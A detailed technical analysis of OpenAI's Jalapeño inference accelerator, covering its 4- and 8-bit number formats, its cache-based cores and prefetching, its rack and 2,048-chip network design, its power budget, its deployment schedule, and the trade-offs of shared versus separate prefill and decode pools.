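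A designer can also speed up the loading of weights. *Low latency matrix multiply unit*, a Google patent (Jouppi and Phelps, 2020), describes an array with two loading chains in each column, so that two weights can enter at a time. This helps with small batches but doesn't fill the empty columns.

Small arrays need more of the wiring and selection circuits that Pope wanted to get rid of. Tokens' numbers enter along the edges, and 64 small arrays have eight times as many rows to feed as one large array. Podcast Digest mentions a compromise from Pope's company, a "splittable" array. In Jalapeño, "support for smaller shapes" could equally mean a splittable array or a set of small ones.

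### MXFP4 and MXFP8

The matrix engine's main formats are MXFP4 and MXFP8. MXFP4 stores each number in four bits, which can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most weights in a model are much smaller than 1, so every block of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale that multiplies them all.

Suppose four of the numbers in a block are 0.70, −0.30, 0.11 and 0.02, and 0.70 is the largest in the whole block. The usual rule is to choose a scale so that the largest number divided by the scale falls between 4 and 8. Here the scale is 1/8, which turns 0.70 into 5.6. The nearest available value is 6, so the chip stores 6, which represents 6 × 1/8, or 0.75.

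MXFP8 works the same way but has 256 patterns for each number. In its more precise variant, the values go up to 448, and the scale for this block is 1/512.

| Original | Stored in MXFP4 | Value | Stored in MXFP8 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.75 | 352 | 0.688 |
| −0.30 | −2 | −0.25 | −160 | −0.313 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.125 | 56 | 0.109 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.020 |

The 4-bit values are off by 7 to 17 per cent, except the smallest, which has been rounded to zero. The 8-bit values are all within about 4 per cent. A model can tolerate these errors because each output is the sum of thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel.

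An unusually large number increases the rounding errors in the rest of its block. If the same block contained a 7.0, the scale would have to be 1. Then 0.70 and −0.30 would become 0.5 and −0.5, and the other two would become zero. Because the blocks are short, the large number affects only 31 others. Nvidia's own 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 and allows scales between the powers of two, which reduces the errors further but makes the scales more complicated to apply.

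The shared scale also keeps the multipliers small. For two blocks with scales $s$ and $t$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{32} (s\,a_i)(t\,b_i) = s\,t\sum_{i=1}^{32} a_i b_i$$

so the cells need to multiply only the 4-bit numbers, and the chip applies the scales once for every 32 products. Since both scales are powers of two, this takes an addition of exponents instead of a real multiplication. The sum of the 32 products fits exactly into 14 bits. An array with 32 rows would add up exactly one block in each column, which would be another reason to keep it small, though nothing published confirms that OpenAI reasoned this way.

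Some part of the chip must convert the results back to 4 bits between one matrix multiplication and the next. It has to find the largest number in each block of 32, choose a scale and round all the values. The vector engine probably does this, in addition to the steps in the first table.

### Out-of-order execution

The simplest cores execute instructions in the order the program lists them. If one instruction has to wait for data, all the instructions behind it wait too. The first TPU worked this way and had about a dozen kinds of instruction.

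Jim Keller, a veteran processor designer, explains on the Lex Fridman Podcast that modern processors instead fetch a large number of instructions, "say 500", work out which ones depend on which, and run the independent ones at the same time. If an out-of-order core has to multiply by matrix A and then rescale vector B, and A is late, it can rescale B in the meantime.

Shan and colleagues describe Jalapeño's cores as out-of-order, which could mean either of two designs. The core could reorder individual instructions, as Keller describes, or each engine could have its own queue of work, so that the vector engine can run ahead when the matrix engine is stalled. Their phrase "decoupled out-of-order units" suggests separate queues. Their example program does too, because it waits on a semaphore, a signal that prefetched data has arrived, and a core that tracked every dependency itself would not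 need the program to include that wait. zartbot leans toward instruction reordering. He had urged Nvidia to add a superscalar core, one that starts several instructions per cycle, to each of its GPU cores, and he thinks Jalapeño has done this.

In either design, reordering can hide only short delays. On a GPU, a read from nearby HBM takes about 290 nanoseconds, which would be nearly 500 cycles at Jalapeño's clock speed. A core that starts four instructions per cycle would get through Keller's 500 instructions in 125 cycles and then sit idle. A matrix instruction can occupy an array for dozens of cycles, but a core working for a single user soon runs out of those too, so the transfer has to start before the core needs the data.

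### One load, with a scratchpad and with a cache

Most AI accelerators handle this with a scratchpad, a small, fast memory with its own addresses that software fills and empties explicitly. Trainium is typical. Before any calculation, the program must copy the inputs from HBM into the scratchpad, and afterwards it must copy the results back. Suppose that a core needs a 4-kilobyte tile of weights:

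1. The program reserves 4 kilobytes of the scratchpad and gives a copy engine the tile's address, destination and size.
2. The copy engine reads the tile from HBM and writes it to the scratchpad.
3. When the last byte has arrived, the copy engine sets a flag.
4. The core, which has been waiting at a barrier for this flag, starts the multiplication.
5. When the multiplication is finished, the program marks the space as free for another tile.

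Jalapeño's cores have an L1 cache instead. A cache keeps copies of recently used data and labels them with their addresses in main memory, so the program doesn't need to reserve any space. The same load goes like this:

1. Well before it needs the tile, the core issues a prefetch, a request to bring the tile's addresses into the cache.
2. The cache checks which parts it already holds and requests the rest from HBM.
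3. The core continues with other work while the pieces arrive.
4. When the core reaches the multiplication, it reads the tile by its ordinary address. If a piece is missing, the core waits for that piece only.
5. The cache later overwrites the tile when it needs the room.

A slice's memory delivers a 4-kilobyte tile in 17 nanoseconds once the data starts to flow. Suppose, for illustration, that the first byte takes 290 nanoseconds to arrive, and that the scratchpad version needs 50 nanoseconds to set up a copy and another 50 to check its flag. If neither version requests the tile in advance, the scratchpad version takes 407 nanoseconds and the cache version takes 307.

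Well-written programs request data in advance, and both schemes can then hide the 290 nanoseconds. The flag checks are harder to hide when there is little work. If eight chips share an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix, each slice has to read 66 kilobytes, or 16 such tiles, in 273 nanoseconds, but 16 flag checks of 50 nanoseconds each would take 800 nanoseconds. The programmer can make one large copy with a single flag, but then the multiplication can't start until all 66 kilobytes have arrived. With large batches, the calculations last long enough to cover these waits, so a scratchpad loses little time. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI chose the cache to avoid such fixed overheads, which other chips have to spread over more work per core.

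An out-of-order core does not need a cache. Tesla's Dojo, a chip for training AI models, combined an out-of-order core with 1.25 megabytes of working memory instead of a cache, and used explicit copies to fill that memory, according to Hackaday's *Tesla's Dojo Is an Interesting CPU Design* (2022).

Jalapeño does seem to be unusual among large data-centre chips in using a cache, but Shan and colleagues slightly overstate the difference when they say that all the other accelerators they have seen use scratchpads. Nvidia's GPUs have an L1 cache, although their fastest matrix programs mostly use the part of it that works as a scratchpad. Google has published the design of a small machine-learning core for small embedded devices. Its 16-kilobyte L1 data cache can prefetch the next piece of data and in some configurations supplies half of the matrix engine's memory bandwidth.

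Bjarke Hammersholt Roune, who worked on TPUs at Google and GPUs at Nvidia, predicts in *Designing AI Chip Hardware and Software* that all AI hardware will eventually become "AI CPUs". An online summary, *designing AI chip hardware and software*, puts Roune's proportions at about 60 per cent of the die for cache, 30 per cent for systolic arrays and 10 per cent for everything else. The first TPU was somewhat similar. Its data buffers took up 37 per cent of the die and its arithmetic 30 per cent, according to a floor plan in lecture slides from Stanford CS348K (2024), but software managed the buffers. Jalapeño has the caches Roune envisages but not the large arrays.

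### When the prefetch is late

Programmers have less control over a cache than over a scratchpad. A scratchpad keeps data until the program removes it, and every read takes the same time. A cache may discard a prefetched tile to make room for other data, and a read takes a few cycles if the data is there but hundreds if it isn't. The program must therefore prefetch data early enough for it to arrive in time, but not so early that the cache discards it before it is used.

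To sustain 240 gigabytes per second with a delay of 290 nanoseconds, a slice must have about 70 kilobytes in transit at any moment, which is a lot for a first-level cache. If the cache requested data in 64-byte pieces, as most processors do, it would have to track nearly 1,100 requests at once, far more than an ordinary core can handle. Jalapeño's caches must therefore be built for this load, perhaps with much larger pieces or several cores sharing the requests. A shorter path to the local HBM slice also helps, because halving the delay would halve the amount of data in transit. OpenAI has not published the delay or the size of the cache.

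It is also unclear whether the hardware or the program controls prefetching. TechInsights describes hardware prefetching, in which circuits have to predict what the core will need. The semaphore example from Shan and colleagues implies that the program issues at least some of the requests. Explicit requests would make more sense for weights, since the program already specifies the order in which it will use them. Neither method can fetch an expert before the router has chosen it. However, DeepSeek's models also have a shared expert in each mixture-of-experts layer that every token uses, and the cores could work on that one while the chosen experts are being fetched.

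Late data in one slice can delay the whole chip, because a collective has to wait for the slowest slice. If each of the 64 slices has a 1 per cent chance of a late prefetch during a step, at least one of them will be late in 47 per cent of steps:

$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47$$

A prefetch pattern that works 99 per cent of the time in one slice may therefore not be good enough. In NVIDIA's LPU, by contrast, software specifies every movement of data so that the chip need not rely on "hardware heuristics".

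OpenAI calls Jalapeño a "clear, predictable programming target", while Shan and colleagues consider its reliance on prefetching less predictable and harder to reason about than explicit copying. Both can be right, because the programmer decides which slice holds each piece of data and when the slices exchange results, but can't predict how long an individual read will take. OpenAI hasn't published how often the cores stall on late data, which would show how much the variation in read times matters. Its published results cover only the speed of whole models and of selected parts of GPT-OSS. OpenAI relies on Codex to find a good prefetch pattern for each matrix shape.

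## Racks, switches and the 2,048-chip network

A large model needs several Jalapeños, which OpenAI installs in pairs of racks. One rack holds the Jalapeños and the other holds ordinary servers, called hosts, that manage them. Most of the details come from Shan and colleagues.

The accelerator rack has 16 trays of eight chips, or 128 chips, plus eight trays of network switches. The host rack has 16 trays, one for each accelerator tray. Each host tray contains two AMD EPYC Turin processors, 1.5 terabytes of memory and a 400-gigabit connection to the rest of the data centre. Eight cables run across the front of the racks from each host tray to its accelerator tray, presumably one per chip. They carry PCIe, the usual link between a computer and its add-on devices. OpenAI named the trays after curries: Katsu for the hosts, Vindaloo for the accelerators and Chana for the switches.

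Roach (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC "Turin" CPUs as hosts. Ho called the choice of AMD "pragmatic" and considered Nvidia's rival processor, Vera, a little less mature as a standalone product.

Nvidia puts the host processors of a GB300 rack in the same trays as the GPUs. OpenAI puts them in a separate rack, which makes them easier to replace without touching the accelerators but takes up more space. OpenAI's system averages 64 Jalapeño chips per rack, while Nvidia's holds 72 GPUs per rack, each with twice Jalapeño's power rating. The lower density matters little to OpenAI because it is limited more by power than by floor space.

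### Where 160 kilowatts go

Shan and colleagues put the accelerator rack at 130 kilowatts, and the accelerator and host racks together at roughly 160. They list the host rack at 50 kilowatts "provisioned", which is the power the data centre has to set aside, and 31 "in production", which is what the hosts are expected to draw. Only the lower figure gives a total of about 160. A data centre that reserved the full 50 would need 180 kilowatts for each pair of racks.

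| Part | Power |
|---|---|
| 128 packages at their 700-watt rating | 90 kW |
| Everything else in the accelerator rack | about 40 kW |
| Host rack in production | 31 kW |
| Both racks | about 160 kW |

The 40 kilowatts in the second row are the rack's total power minus the packages' ratings. This power would have to cover the switches, the cooling equipment inside the rack and the losses in converting electricity to the low voltages that chips use.

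If the 130-kilowatt figure is based on 700 watts per package instead of the 550 that OpenAI measured, the accelerator rack would draw about 111 kilowatts in practice, and the two racks together about 142.

The whole system therefore needs about 1.25 kilowatts for every 700-watt chip. An operator with a fixed power supply has to plan with the larger number.

### The local domain

The 128 chips in a rack form the local domain, where each chip can send 600 gigabytes per second while receiving at the same rate. The links use Ethernet, the standard in most data-centre networks. Copper cables at the back of the rack connect the chips to six switch trays, each with one Broadcom Tomahawk 6 switch chip that handles 102.4 terabits per second.

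In bits, 600 gigabytes per second is 4.8 terabits, so the chips and the switches match exactly:

$$128 \times 4.8\ \text{Tb/s} = 614.4\ \text{Tb/s} = 6 \times 102.4\ \text{Tb/s}$$

Each individual connection, called a lane, carries 200 gigabits per second, so a chip needs 24 lanes for its local traffic, or four to each of the six switches. With 128 chips in the rack, each switch receives 4 × 128 = 512 lanes, the most it can take. Because every chip connects to every switch, any chip can reach any other in the rack through a single switch. If one switch fails, every chip still has 20 of its 24 lanes, or 500 gigabytes per second.

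Shan and colleagues also write that the I/O chiplet has "32 lanes of 800G", of which 24 serve the local domain and eight the global one. The lane speed can't be right, because at 800 gigabits per second per lane the local links alone would carry 2,400 gigabytes per second, four times the total given in the same sentence. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI confirmed 200-gigabit links in the question session after its talk. The cable count in SemiAnalysis's own article is consistent with that. It lists 48 pairs of wires per chip for local traffic, exactly the number 24 lanes need with one pair for each direction. The "800G" may be the total bandwidth mistakenly given as the lane speed, since 32 lanes of 200 gigabits per second carry 800 gigabytes per second.

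### From 128 chips to 2,048

Each chip's other eight lanes, with a combined 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, connect it to the global domain, which joins sixteen accelerator racks, or 2,048 chips. ServeTheHome and Tom's Hardware both report that OpenAI described the topology as a "half-flattened" two-level Clos network.

A Clos network builds a large switch out of many small ones. Suppose eight chips with one link each have to be connected using four-port switches. Four lower switches, called leaves, each use two ports for chips and two for links upwards. Two upper switches, called spines, each connect to all four leaves. A message to a chip on the same leaf passes through one switch, and a message to any other chip passes through three (the sender's leaf, a spine and the receiver's leaf). Each leaf has as many links going up as down, so all eight chips can send at full speed if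 traffic is spread evenly over the spines.

A larger network works the same way but becomes expensive. To let each of the 2,048 Jalapeños send data to any other at the full 800 gigabytes per second, OpenAI would need 256 Tomahawk 6 chips as leaves and 128 as spines. Copper cables can't carry such fast signals very far, so every link between a leaf and a spine in another rack would also need an optical transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light.

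OpenAI has not publicly explained "half-flattened". It most likely means that the network has two levels for only part of each chip's traffic. Three-quarters of a chip's bandwidth ends at the switches in its own rack, which form a flat, single-level network, and the remaining quarter continues to other racks. Engineers also use "flattened" for networks that connect leaf switches directly to one another, without spines, and that meaning would fit SemiAnalysis's account of the global domain.

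In that account, each rack has two switch trays for global traffic, and Shan and colleagues think each tray contains two Tomahawk 6 chips. The link budget supports their guess. A rack's 128 chips send 204.8 terabits per second into the global network. Two switch chips would have only enough capacity to receive that traffic, with no ports left for the other racks. Four have twice the capacity, so half their ports can connect to the rack's chips and half to other racks. Sixteen racks would then contain 160 switch chips, 96 local and 64 global, compared with 384 for the full Clos. They would need 2,048 transceivers of 1.6 terabits each, compared with about 16,400.

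Shan and colleagues also infer that the optical links between racks pass through optical circuit switches. These switches redirect light from one fibre to another, often with tiny mirrors, without reading the data. They add almost no delay and use little power, but they can't choose a path for each message because each incoming fibre leads to one outgoing fibre until the operator changes the setting. Shan and colleagues introduce the switches with "we think" in one place and list them as fact in another. Neither report of OpenAI's slides mentions them.

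If the inference is correct, each rack has 128 outgoing optical links to divide among 15 other racks, which is eight or nine for each. That works well when traffic is spread evenly. When two racks exchange much more data than the others, the operator could give them more links, or send the traffic that their direct links can't carry through a third rack. The operator could also redirect the links of a rack that is out of service.

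Shan and colleagues call the global domain "rail-only", with eight rails, but it is unclear what each rail connects. In large training clusters, a rail is a separate network for the accelerators that occupy the same position in each server. If the term means the same here, the eight rails would match the eight chips in a tray, and a chip in position three would have to use its local network first to reach a chip in position five in another rack. But each chip also has eight global lanes, so every rail could instead take one lane from each chip.

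### The traffic of one layer

OpenAI uses the faster links for tensor parallelism and the slower ones for expert parallelism. In tensor parallelism, several chips each hold part of every matrix and work on the same tokens. In expert parallelism, each chip holds different experts.

One layer of DeepSeek-V3 illustrates the difference in traffic. Suppose that a group of 32 chips in one rack splits the attention step for 256 tokens, and other groups of 32 do the same for their own tokens. The experts are spread over all sixteen racks. The numbers below assume 16 bits per value, except for vectors sent to the experts, which use 8.

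1. Each of the 32 chips computes attention for four of the model's 128 heads, for all 256 tokens. After the next multiplication, it has a partial sum of 7,168 numbers for every token.
2. The chips add up their partial sums. Each chip takes charge of eight tokens, so it sends its partial sums for the other 248 to its neighbours.
3. Each chip runs the router for its eight tokens and sends every vector to eight experts, most of them in other racks.
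4. The chips that hold those experts do the calculation and send the results back.
5. Each chip combines the results for its eight tokens and sends the finished vectors to the other 31 chips, which need them for the next layer.

| Exchange | Type | Sent by each chip | Time at 600 GB/s | Time at 200 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up partial sums | Tensor | 3.6 MB | 5.9 µs | 17.8 µs |
| Sending tokens to experts | Expert | 0.5 MB | 0.8 µs | 2.3 µs |
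| Returning the results | Expert | 0.9 MB | 1.5 µs | 4.6 µs |
| Sharing the finished vectors | Tensor | 3.6 MB | 5.9 µs | 17.8 µs |

Tensor parallelism moves about five times as much data as expert parallelism, because every chip in the group exchanges data for every token, while an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. With OpenAI's assignment of traffic to links, the four exchanges take about 19 microseconds per layer. If the two kinds of traffic swapped links, the exchanges would take 38 microseconds, adding 1.1 milliseconds to the time between tokens over the model's 58 mixture-of-experts layers.

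These transfer times assume full speed, which expert traffic rarely reaches because it is uneven and bursty. But the software can overlap some of the transfers with computation.

With a single user, bandwidth hardly matters because each chip sends only about 14 kilobytes per tensor-parallel exchange, which takes 0.02 microseconds on the local links. The fixed delays are much longer, and they also favour the local domain, because a message passes through one switch within the rack and at least two to reach another rack. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI designed both domains for low latency, but the company has not published a latency figure for either.

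With tensor parallelism, adding chips stops helping once the pieces of each matrix get too small, as in the earlier example with 128 chips. Expert parallelism can spread a model over many chips without cutting its matrices into smaller and smaller pieces.

### Compared with Nvidia's 72

A GB300 rack has 72 GPUs, connected by Nvidia's NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. For each domain, the table gives the sum of the chips' peak figures.

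| | GB300 rack | Jalapeño rack | Sixteen Jalapeño racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 128 | 2,048 |
| Combined package rating | 101 kW | 90 kW | 1.4 MW |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,971 TB/s | 31,500 TB/s |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 1.1 EFLOP/s | 1.7 EFLOP/s | 27 EFLOP/s |
| Network speed per chip, each direction | 900 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

One Jalapeño rack is the fairer match for a GB300 rack. It has 1.8 times as many chips and 3.4 times the memory bandwidth at a slightly lower combined rating, though its hosts need a second rack. Each Jalapeño chip has a slower network connection than a GB300. Its local links have about 4 per cent as much bandwidth as its memory, compared with about 11 per cent for the GB300, so OpenAI's design depends more on keeping weights and KV caches in place.

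Comparing Jalapeño's 2,048-chip network with the 72 GPUs that NVLink connects in an Nvidia rack exaggerates the difference, because Nvidia's racks also connect to one another. On the GB300, those connections run at 100 gigabytes per second per GPU. Jalapeño's global links are twice as fast, which is useful, but they are still much slower than NVLink.

### Who needs 2,048 chips

No current model is large enough to need the global domain. One rack has 29.7 terabytes of fast memory, enough for nearly sixty copies of a trillion-weight model at 4 bits. Shan and colleagues defend the large domain as an option for future models with 10 to 20 trillion weights, or for contexts of 2 to 4 million tokens. Even 20 trillion weights would take only 10 terabytes at 4 bits, leaving two-thirds of a rack's memory for KV caches.

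The stronger argument for the global domain is speed. When a busy server uses all the experts of a 20-trillion-weight model in one pass, each of 128 chips has to read 78 gigabytes of weights, which takes 5.1 milliseconds. With 2,048 chips, each reads 4.9 gigabytes in 0.3 milliseconds. For a one-trillion-weight model, one rack can already read the weights in 0.25 milliseconds, and spreading the model further would add more communication time than it saved in reading. So the global domain is mainly useful for much larger models.

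Long contexts are a weaker reason. At the cache size that Davies and colleagues calculated for DeepSeek-V3, a 4-million-token conversation would need about 134 gigabytes. A rack holding a 20-trillion-weight model would have enough free memory for nearly 150 such conversations, if the model compressed its cache as well as DeepSeek's does. With a cache like Llama 3 405B's, each conversation would need about a terabyte, and the rack would have room for only 20.

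OpenAI gives a different reason, which also applies to smaller models. In a large domain, an entire workload can stay within one connected system, so less data has to move between systems. An operator can also assign chips more freely. If one job needs 40 chips and another needs 100, they don't fit into one rack of 128, but they can also use chips in the next rack at a third of the speed.

The cost of the global network seems modest. Shan and colleagues put the networks of both domains at about 10 per cent of the system's total cost. The global network has 40 per cent of the switch chips in their layout and all of the optics, so it might account for half of that. OpenAI would then have to get about 5 per cent more work out of its chips to justify the global network.

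Failures are a bigger concern. At an illustrative rate of one failure per chip every five years, a group of 72 chips would have a failure every 25 days, a rack of 128 every two weeks and a domain of 2,048 every 21 hours. If one copy of a model used all 2,048 chips, every failure could interrupt all of its users. If the domain instead ran 64 copies on 32 chips each, a failure would interrupt only one copy, and the large domain would help recovery because the software could start a replacement on spare chips in any of the sixteen racks.

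Shan and colleagues mention that OpenAI invested in tray-level redundancy, but give no details. OpenAI is collecting reliability data with data-centre partners until January 2027. It has not published failure rates or any measurement of the global network. The published tests used at most 32 chips, which is a quarter of one rack and a small part of that network.

### Deployment by December 2026

The racks are arriving on schedule. When OpenAI and Broadcom announced their partnership, they planned for the first racks in the second half of 2026 and the full 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 (OpenAI, 2025).

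Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors on 2 September 2026 that the company had shipped Jalapeño during the quarter that ended in early August, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call. Tan referred to "production shipments" of Google's newest chip but did not describe the Jalapeño shipments that way. The Jalapeño shipments were probably engineering samples, because Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that OpenAI had only engineering samples, and OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production.

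On 2 October, Roach reported that Jalapeños were deployed with their AMD hosts. OpenAI had promised to start deployment by the end of the year, so it met that goal early. Neither company has published the number of racks in service, but it is probably small, since Axios reported in August that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026.

OpenAI's next goal is to deploy 100 megawatts of its chips, according to Shan and colleagues. At 160 kilowatts per pair of racks, that is enough for about 80,000 chips. AllMind's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, a transcript from June, records a "contractual commitment" to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, and Tan said in September that the plan was on track. That would supply about 8,100 pairs of racks with just over a million chips, or some 500 global domains. The number would be lower if the 1.3 gigawatts also have to power the buildings' cooling.

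Some of this may slip into 2028, because Shan and colleagues expect most of the 2027 output towards the end of the year and racks take time to install. Tan also warned that chips may arrive before there is anywhere to put them. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that he named unfinished data centres and the memory shortage as possible causes of delay. A million Jalapeños would need six million stacks of HBM4 memory.

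Money is another constraint. Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion went to a one-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic. If OpenAI's systems cost about as much per gigawatt, 1.3 gigawatts would require about $45 billion.

### The second and third generations

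Tan said in September that Jalapeño's successor was approaching tape-out. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) also described OpenAI as preparing for tape-out. Jalapeño took about 11 months from tape-out to its first reported deployment. At the same pace, a second chip that taped out around the end of 2026 would reach data centres in late 2027. That fits Broadcom's forecast that OpenAI will deploy more than 5 gigawatts of the two chips combined in 2028. Deployment on that scale would leave at most about 3.7 gigawatts for 2029 under the original agreement.

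OpenAI has given only broad aims for these chips. ServeTheHome's account of the roadmap slide lists better performance per watt for the second generation and economical low-latency serving for the third, which is already in development.

The network could also grow with Broadcom's Tomahawk 7, which has taped out and doubles the capacity of a switch chip to about 200 terabits per second. Six of these switch chips could connect 256 Jalapeño chips at their current local speed, or 128 at twice that speed. OpenAI has not said whether it will use them.

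Samsung may also play a larger role in the later chips. In September, Harrison Kim, who runs OpenAI's Korean business, spoke of "joint production and research" with Samsung on next-generation chips, in remarks carried by Euronext. Samsung would not confirm anything about its customers. Kim's phrase could mean that Samsung will manufacture the processor, as TSMC does for Jalapeño, or only that it will supply more memory. According to TrendForce, the Korean press has warned that it is too early to read the remark as a manufacturing order.

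## Built for every phase of inference, and not for training

OpenAI designed Jalapeño for inference, not training, and chose not to specialise it for any one phase of inference, so the same chips handle prefill, drafting and decode. Many companies that serve models on GPUs run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. Shan and colleagues were surprised that OpenAI does not, because Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs benefit significantly from the separation.

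*DualScale* (2026), a study of energy use in model serving, describes the usual arrangement, in which a chip in the prefill pool processes the prompt and builds the KV cache. It sends the cache over the network to a chip in the decode pool, which generates the answer. Because the pools are separate, long prompts no longer delay other users' answers, and the operator can enlarge either pool without changing the other.

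### One pool or two

OpenAI prefers one balanced chip that switches off the blocks a phase doesn't need, according to ServeTheHome's report on the slides. Each phase leaves some part of a chip underused, which is the appeal of a specialised chip for each phase. But OpenAI argues that when demand shifts between phases, a chip built for one of them can have little to do while still drawing power. Separate pools of chips also have to send KV caches across the network.

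Suppose that 100 chips serve requests that each take 0.6 seconds of one chip's time for prefill and 0.4 seconds for decode. With 60 chips assigned to prefill and 40 to decode, the system can serve 100 requests a second and every chip is busy. zartbot gives the general rule, which is that the tightest pool limits the whole system. If the pools have $C_p$ and $C_d$ chips, and a request needs $w_p$ and $w_d$ seconds of chip time in them, then

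$$\text{requests per second} = \min\left(\frac{C_p}{w_p},\ \frac{C_d}{w_d}\right)$$

If demand reverses, so that prefill takes 0.4 seconds and decode 0.6, the prefill pool could handle 150 requests a second but the decode pool only 67. The system then serves 67, and 33 prefill chips are idle. In a shared pool, each request still takes one second of chip time, so 100 chips still serve 100 requests a second.

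| Share of work, prefill/decode | Fixed split of 60/40 | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 75 per second | 100 per second |
| 60/40 | 100 | 100 |
| 50/50 | 80 | 100 |
| 40/60 | 67 | 100 |

The total amount of work can change as well. An AI agent sends a long, mostly unchanged history with every step, so the system can reuse the KV cache from the previous step. If 7,000 of 8,000 prompt tokens are already in the cache, prefill in the original example drops from 0.6 seconds to about 0.08. The shared pool could then serve about 210 requests a second. The split system would still serve 100, because decode takes as long as before.

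The example assumes that chips work equally fast in the split and shared systems. If splitting them made every chip 1.5 times as fast, the split system would match the shared one even at a 40/60 mix, and would beat it at any mix closer to the original.

It also assumes that the operator can't move chips between pools. If both pools use the same kind of chip, the operator can reassign 20 of them and return to 100 requests a second. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) lists a system, DOPD, that adjusts the ratio dynamically. According to *DualScale*, reconfiguring a serving system has high overhead, but separate pools make it less frequent because the operator can adjust one phase alone.

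OpenAI's objection therefore applies fully only to fleets that mix different chips, where a prefill chip can't take over decode. Nothing in the published design would stop OpenAI from dividing its Jalapeños into prefill and decode pools if the mix of work became steady enough.

### Switching off idle blocks

ServeTheHome's account of the slides describes idle blocks as "gated" and unused units as "going dark", which could mean either clock gating or power gating. Clock gating stops a block's clock signal, so its transistors stop switching but still leak some current. Power gating also cuts the block's power supply, which stops most of the leakage, but the block takes longer to wake up.

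Power gating would be harder to use when prefill and decode share a chip. The matrix units may be busy for a few milliseconds and then nearly idle for the next few, so gating them would save power only if they could turn back on quickly.

Jalapeño drew at most 550 watts in OpenAI's tests, which is below its rating. That is consistent with gating but is only weak evidence of it, since any processor uses less power when part of it is idle. OpenAI has not published how much power a gated block or an idle chip draws.

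An idle package still has to refresh its memory and keep its network links running. In the 40/60 example, suppose that a busy chip draws 550 watts and an idle one draws 150, a figure chosen only for illustration. The shared pool then uses 550 joules per request, while the split system uses 625, or 14 per cent more. Losing a third of the throughput is a bigger problem. An operator short of electricity has to reserve power for all 100 chips, including the 33 that are idle.

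A balanced chip wastes some silicon, because a block still takes up space when it is switched off. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens multiplied by one matrix, Jalapeño's memory was busy only about a quarter of the time. A chip designed for prefill could use cheaper memory than HBM4, which is scarce. OpenAI accepts this waste because electricity limits it more than the cost of chips does.

### What it costs to move the cache

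The time to move a KV cache depends on the model, the length of the conversation and the network. The table uses the cache sizes that Davies and colleagues calculated, and assumes that the whole cache travels over a single link. The first two speeds are for Jalapeño's local and global links, and the third is for the 400-gigabit connection between each host tray and the rest of the data centre.

| Cache | Size | 600 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
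|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 8,000 tokens | 0.27 GB | 0.4 ms | 1.3 ms | 5.4 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3, 100,000 tokens | 3.4 GB | 5.6 ms | 17 ms | 67 ms |
| Llama 3 405B, 64,000 tokens | 15.75 GB | 26 ms | 79 ms | 315 ms |

Jalapeño's fastest complete answer on DeepSeek R1 took 1.65 seconds with an 8,000-token prompt, so a cache transfer of about a millisecond would hardly matter. The system can also overlap most of the transfer with prefill by sending each layer's cache as soon as that layer is finished. But the delay is substantial for long conversations with an uncompressed cache, or over an ordinary data-centre network.

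Energy is a weaker reason to keep the cache in place. At the best efficiency OpenAI reported for DeepSeek R1, about 19.6 prompt and answer tokens per joule, a request with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out uses about 460 joules. Moving its cache would use 0.2 joules, even at a high estimate of 100 picojoules per bit. The power saved on the links themselves is therefore tiny, although Shan and colleagues describe local caches as largely a way to save power and latency.

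Agents make the transfers more frequent. When a tool returns a result, the system has to run prefill on the new text, which requires the keys and values of everything before it. The decode pool must send back what it has added to the cache, or the whole cache if the prefill pool hasn't kept a copy. Keeping two copies avoids most of the traffic but uses twice the memory.

Transfers in real systems are often slower than link speeds suggest. zartbot reports that changing the transfer protocol in one commercial service with separate pools cut the time to first token by 40 per cent. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026), a planning tool for GPU fleets, assumes that the transfer adds 1.8 times the raw prefill time. In one of its examples, separate pools still cut the cost by 35 to 46 per cent, and were unusable only when the first token had to arrive within 100 milliseconds. The delay matters less to OpenAI,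 whose preferred metric is time to last token, than it would to a company that promises a fast first token.

### The case for separate pools

The best argument for separation is that prefill and decode delay each other when they share chips. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion weights per token, so an 8,000-token prompt takes roughly 590 trillion operations. Eight Jalapeños would need at least 5.5 milliseconds for this, and longer at realistic speeds. Other users on those chips would wait about as long as it takes to generate four tokens at Jalapeño's fastest DeepSeek speed. The software can spread out the wait by processing the prompt in smaller pieces between decode passes, but the chips still have to do the work.

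Prefill and decode also work best at different power settings. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) tested GPUs that handled both phases. A setting chosen for efficient decode made the slowest 1 per cent of first tokens take about 11 times as long when a burst of prompts arrived. A setting that protected prefill lost about a third of the possible gain in decode efficiency. With separate pools, each GPU can keep the setting that suits its phase. Jalapeño's gating should help with this problem inside one chip, but OpenAI has not shown how well it works when prompts arrive in bursts.

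Forys, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Disaggregation Pay?*, simulated running the phases of inference on separate pools of hardware. For AI agents, whose prompts averaged 38,000 tokens in one set of computer-use tasks, separate pools of current GPUs raised throughput by up to 75 or 82 per cent, depending on the comparison. For ordinary chat, the gain was at most 29 per cent. With hardware designed for each phase, throughput roughly doubled.

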